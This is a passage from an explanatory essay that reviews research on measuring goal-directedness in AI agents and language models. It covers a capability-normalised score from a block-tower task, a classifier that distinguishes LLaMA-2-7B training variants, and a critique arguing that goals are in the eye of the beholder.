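The key might also attract the agent in either of two ways. It might pull the agent closer, as the smell of food pulls the gradient follower into the U-shaped wall, or it might become a second goal to which the agent plans a route. The 17% figure is consistent with both. Putting the useless key behind a U-shaped wall would show the difference, because only an agent that plans its way to the key would go around the wall.

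### Unwilling or unable

An agent that detours to a useless key can obviously find a shorter route, so the detour does not come from a lack of ability. In harder tasks it is difficult to tell whether an agent failed because it could not do better or because it did not try. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's abilities for a given goal. They measure it as

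(actual score − random score) ÷ (score with full use of abilities − random score).

One of their tasks was to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. The model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%. For a block 8 cm high, one measurement is off by about 0.8 cm, while the average of 16 is off by about 0.2 cm. The researchers estimated a model's ability by having it measure one block as a separate task. They then simulated how tall its towers would be if it always measured that well.

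Suppose two models both build towers averaging 16 cm, and picking blocks at random gives 15 cm. If the first model could have reached 16.5 cm, it scores 1 ÷ 1.5 = 0.67. If the second could have reached 17 cm, it scores 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5. They perform equally well, but the second scores lower because it uses less of its ability.

Most of the models, which dated from early 2025 or before, were not fully goal-directed. They often took too few measurements when measuring was only part of a larger task. Encouraging prompts helped only a little. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score.

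Everitt and colleagues describe the shortfall as unwillingness, but keeping track of several subtasks at once may be a separate ability. A model that lacks it would appear unwilling even if it were using all the abilities it has. The measure also does not test for foresight, and was not designed to. Controller A, which has no forecast, could get a full score by performing as well as is possible without one.

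### Training a classifier to recognise goals

In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera tried to detect goal-directedness without first naming a goal. They reasoned that a policy has to look ahead if only a few states bring a reward, so they compared how likely a policy is to arise from sparse rewards with how likely it is to arise from ordinary ones. If the two sources are equally common and a classifier gives a policy an 80% chance of coming from sparse rewards, the policy's score is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4.

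To apply this to a language model, they trained three versions of LLaMA-2-7B on maths problems. One learned from its error on a single random token in each text, another from ten tokens and the third from every token. A classifier given only the models' internal activity could tell the versions apart, even after training on a different set of maths problems. It placed the ten-token version between the other two.

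This shows that the way a model was trained has a detectable effect on it, but it is doubtful that the effect is goal-directedness. A model that learns from one random token does not need to look further ahead than one that learns from all of them, because both are still learning to predict the next token. Xu and Rivera present the sparse training only as an analogy to sparse rewards.

Rajcic and Søgaard, in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that networks can pursue the same goal in quite different ways internally. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and tested whether a classifier could tell which task a network had learned from its weights (the strengths of its connections). The classifier did no better than chance. They also argue that a goal need not lie wholly inside the agent, since a mouse that has learned to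 find cheese may be aware only of looking for something yellow.

The experiment gives good reason not to expect one universal sign of a goal, but it is a weak objection to probing in general. Two networks can behave identically with their units in a different order, which scrambles the list of weights. Xu and Rivera instead used activity from versions of the same original model. Bush and colleagues likewise looked for specific future moves in a single network, and checked what they found by changing it. Xu and Rivera did not report a similar check, such as altering the activity their classifier relies on to see whether the model becomes less far-sighted.
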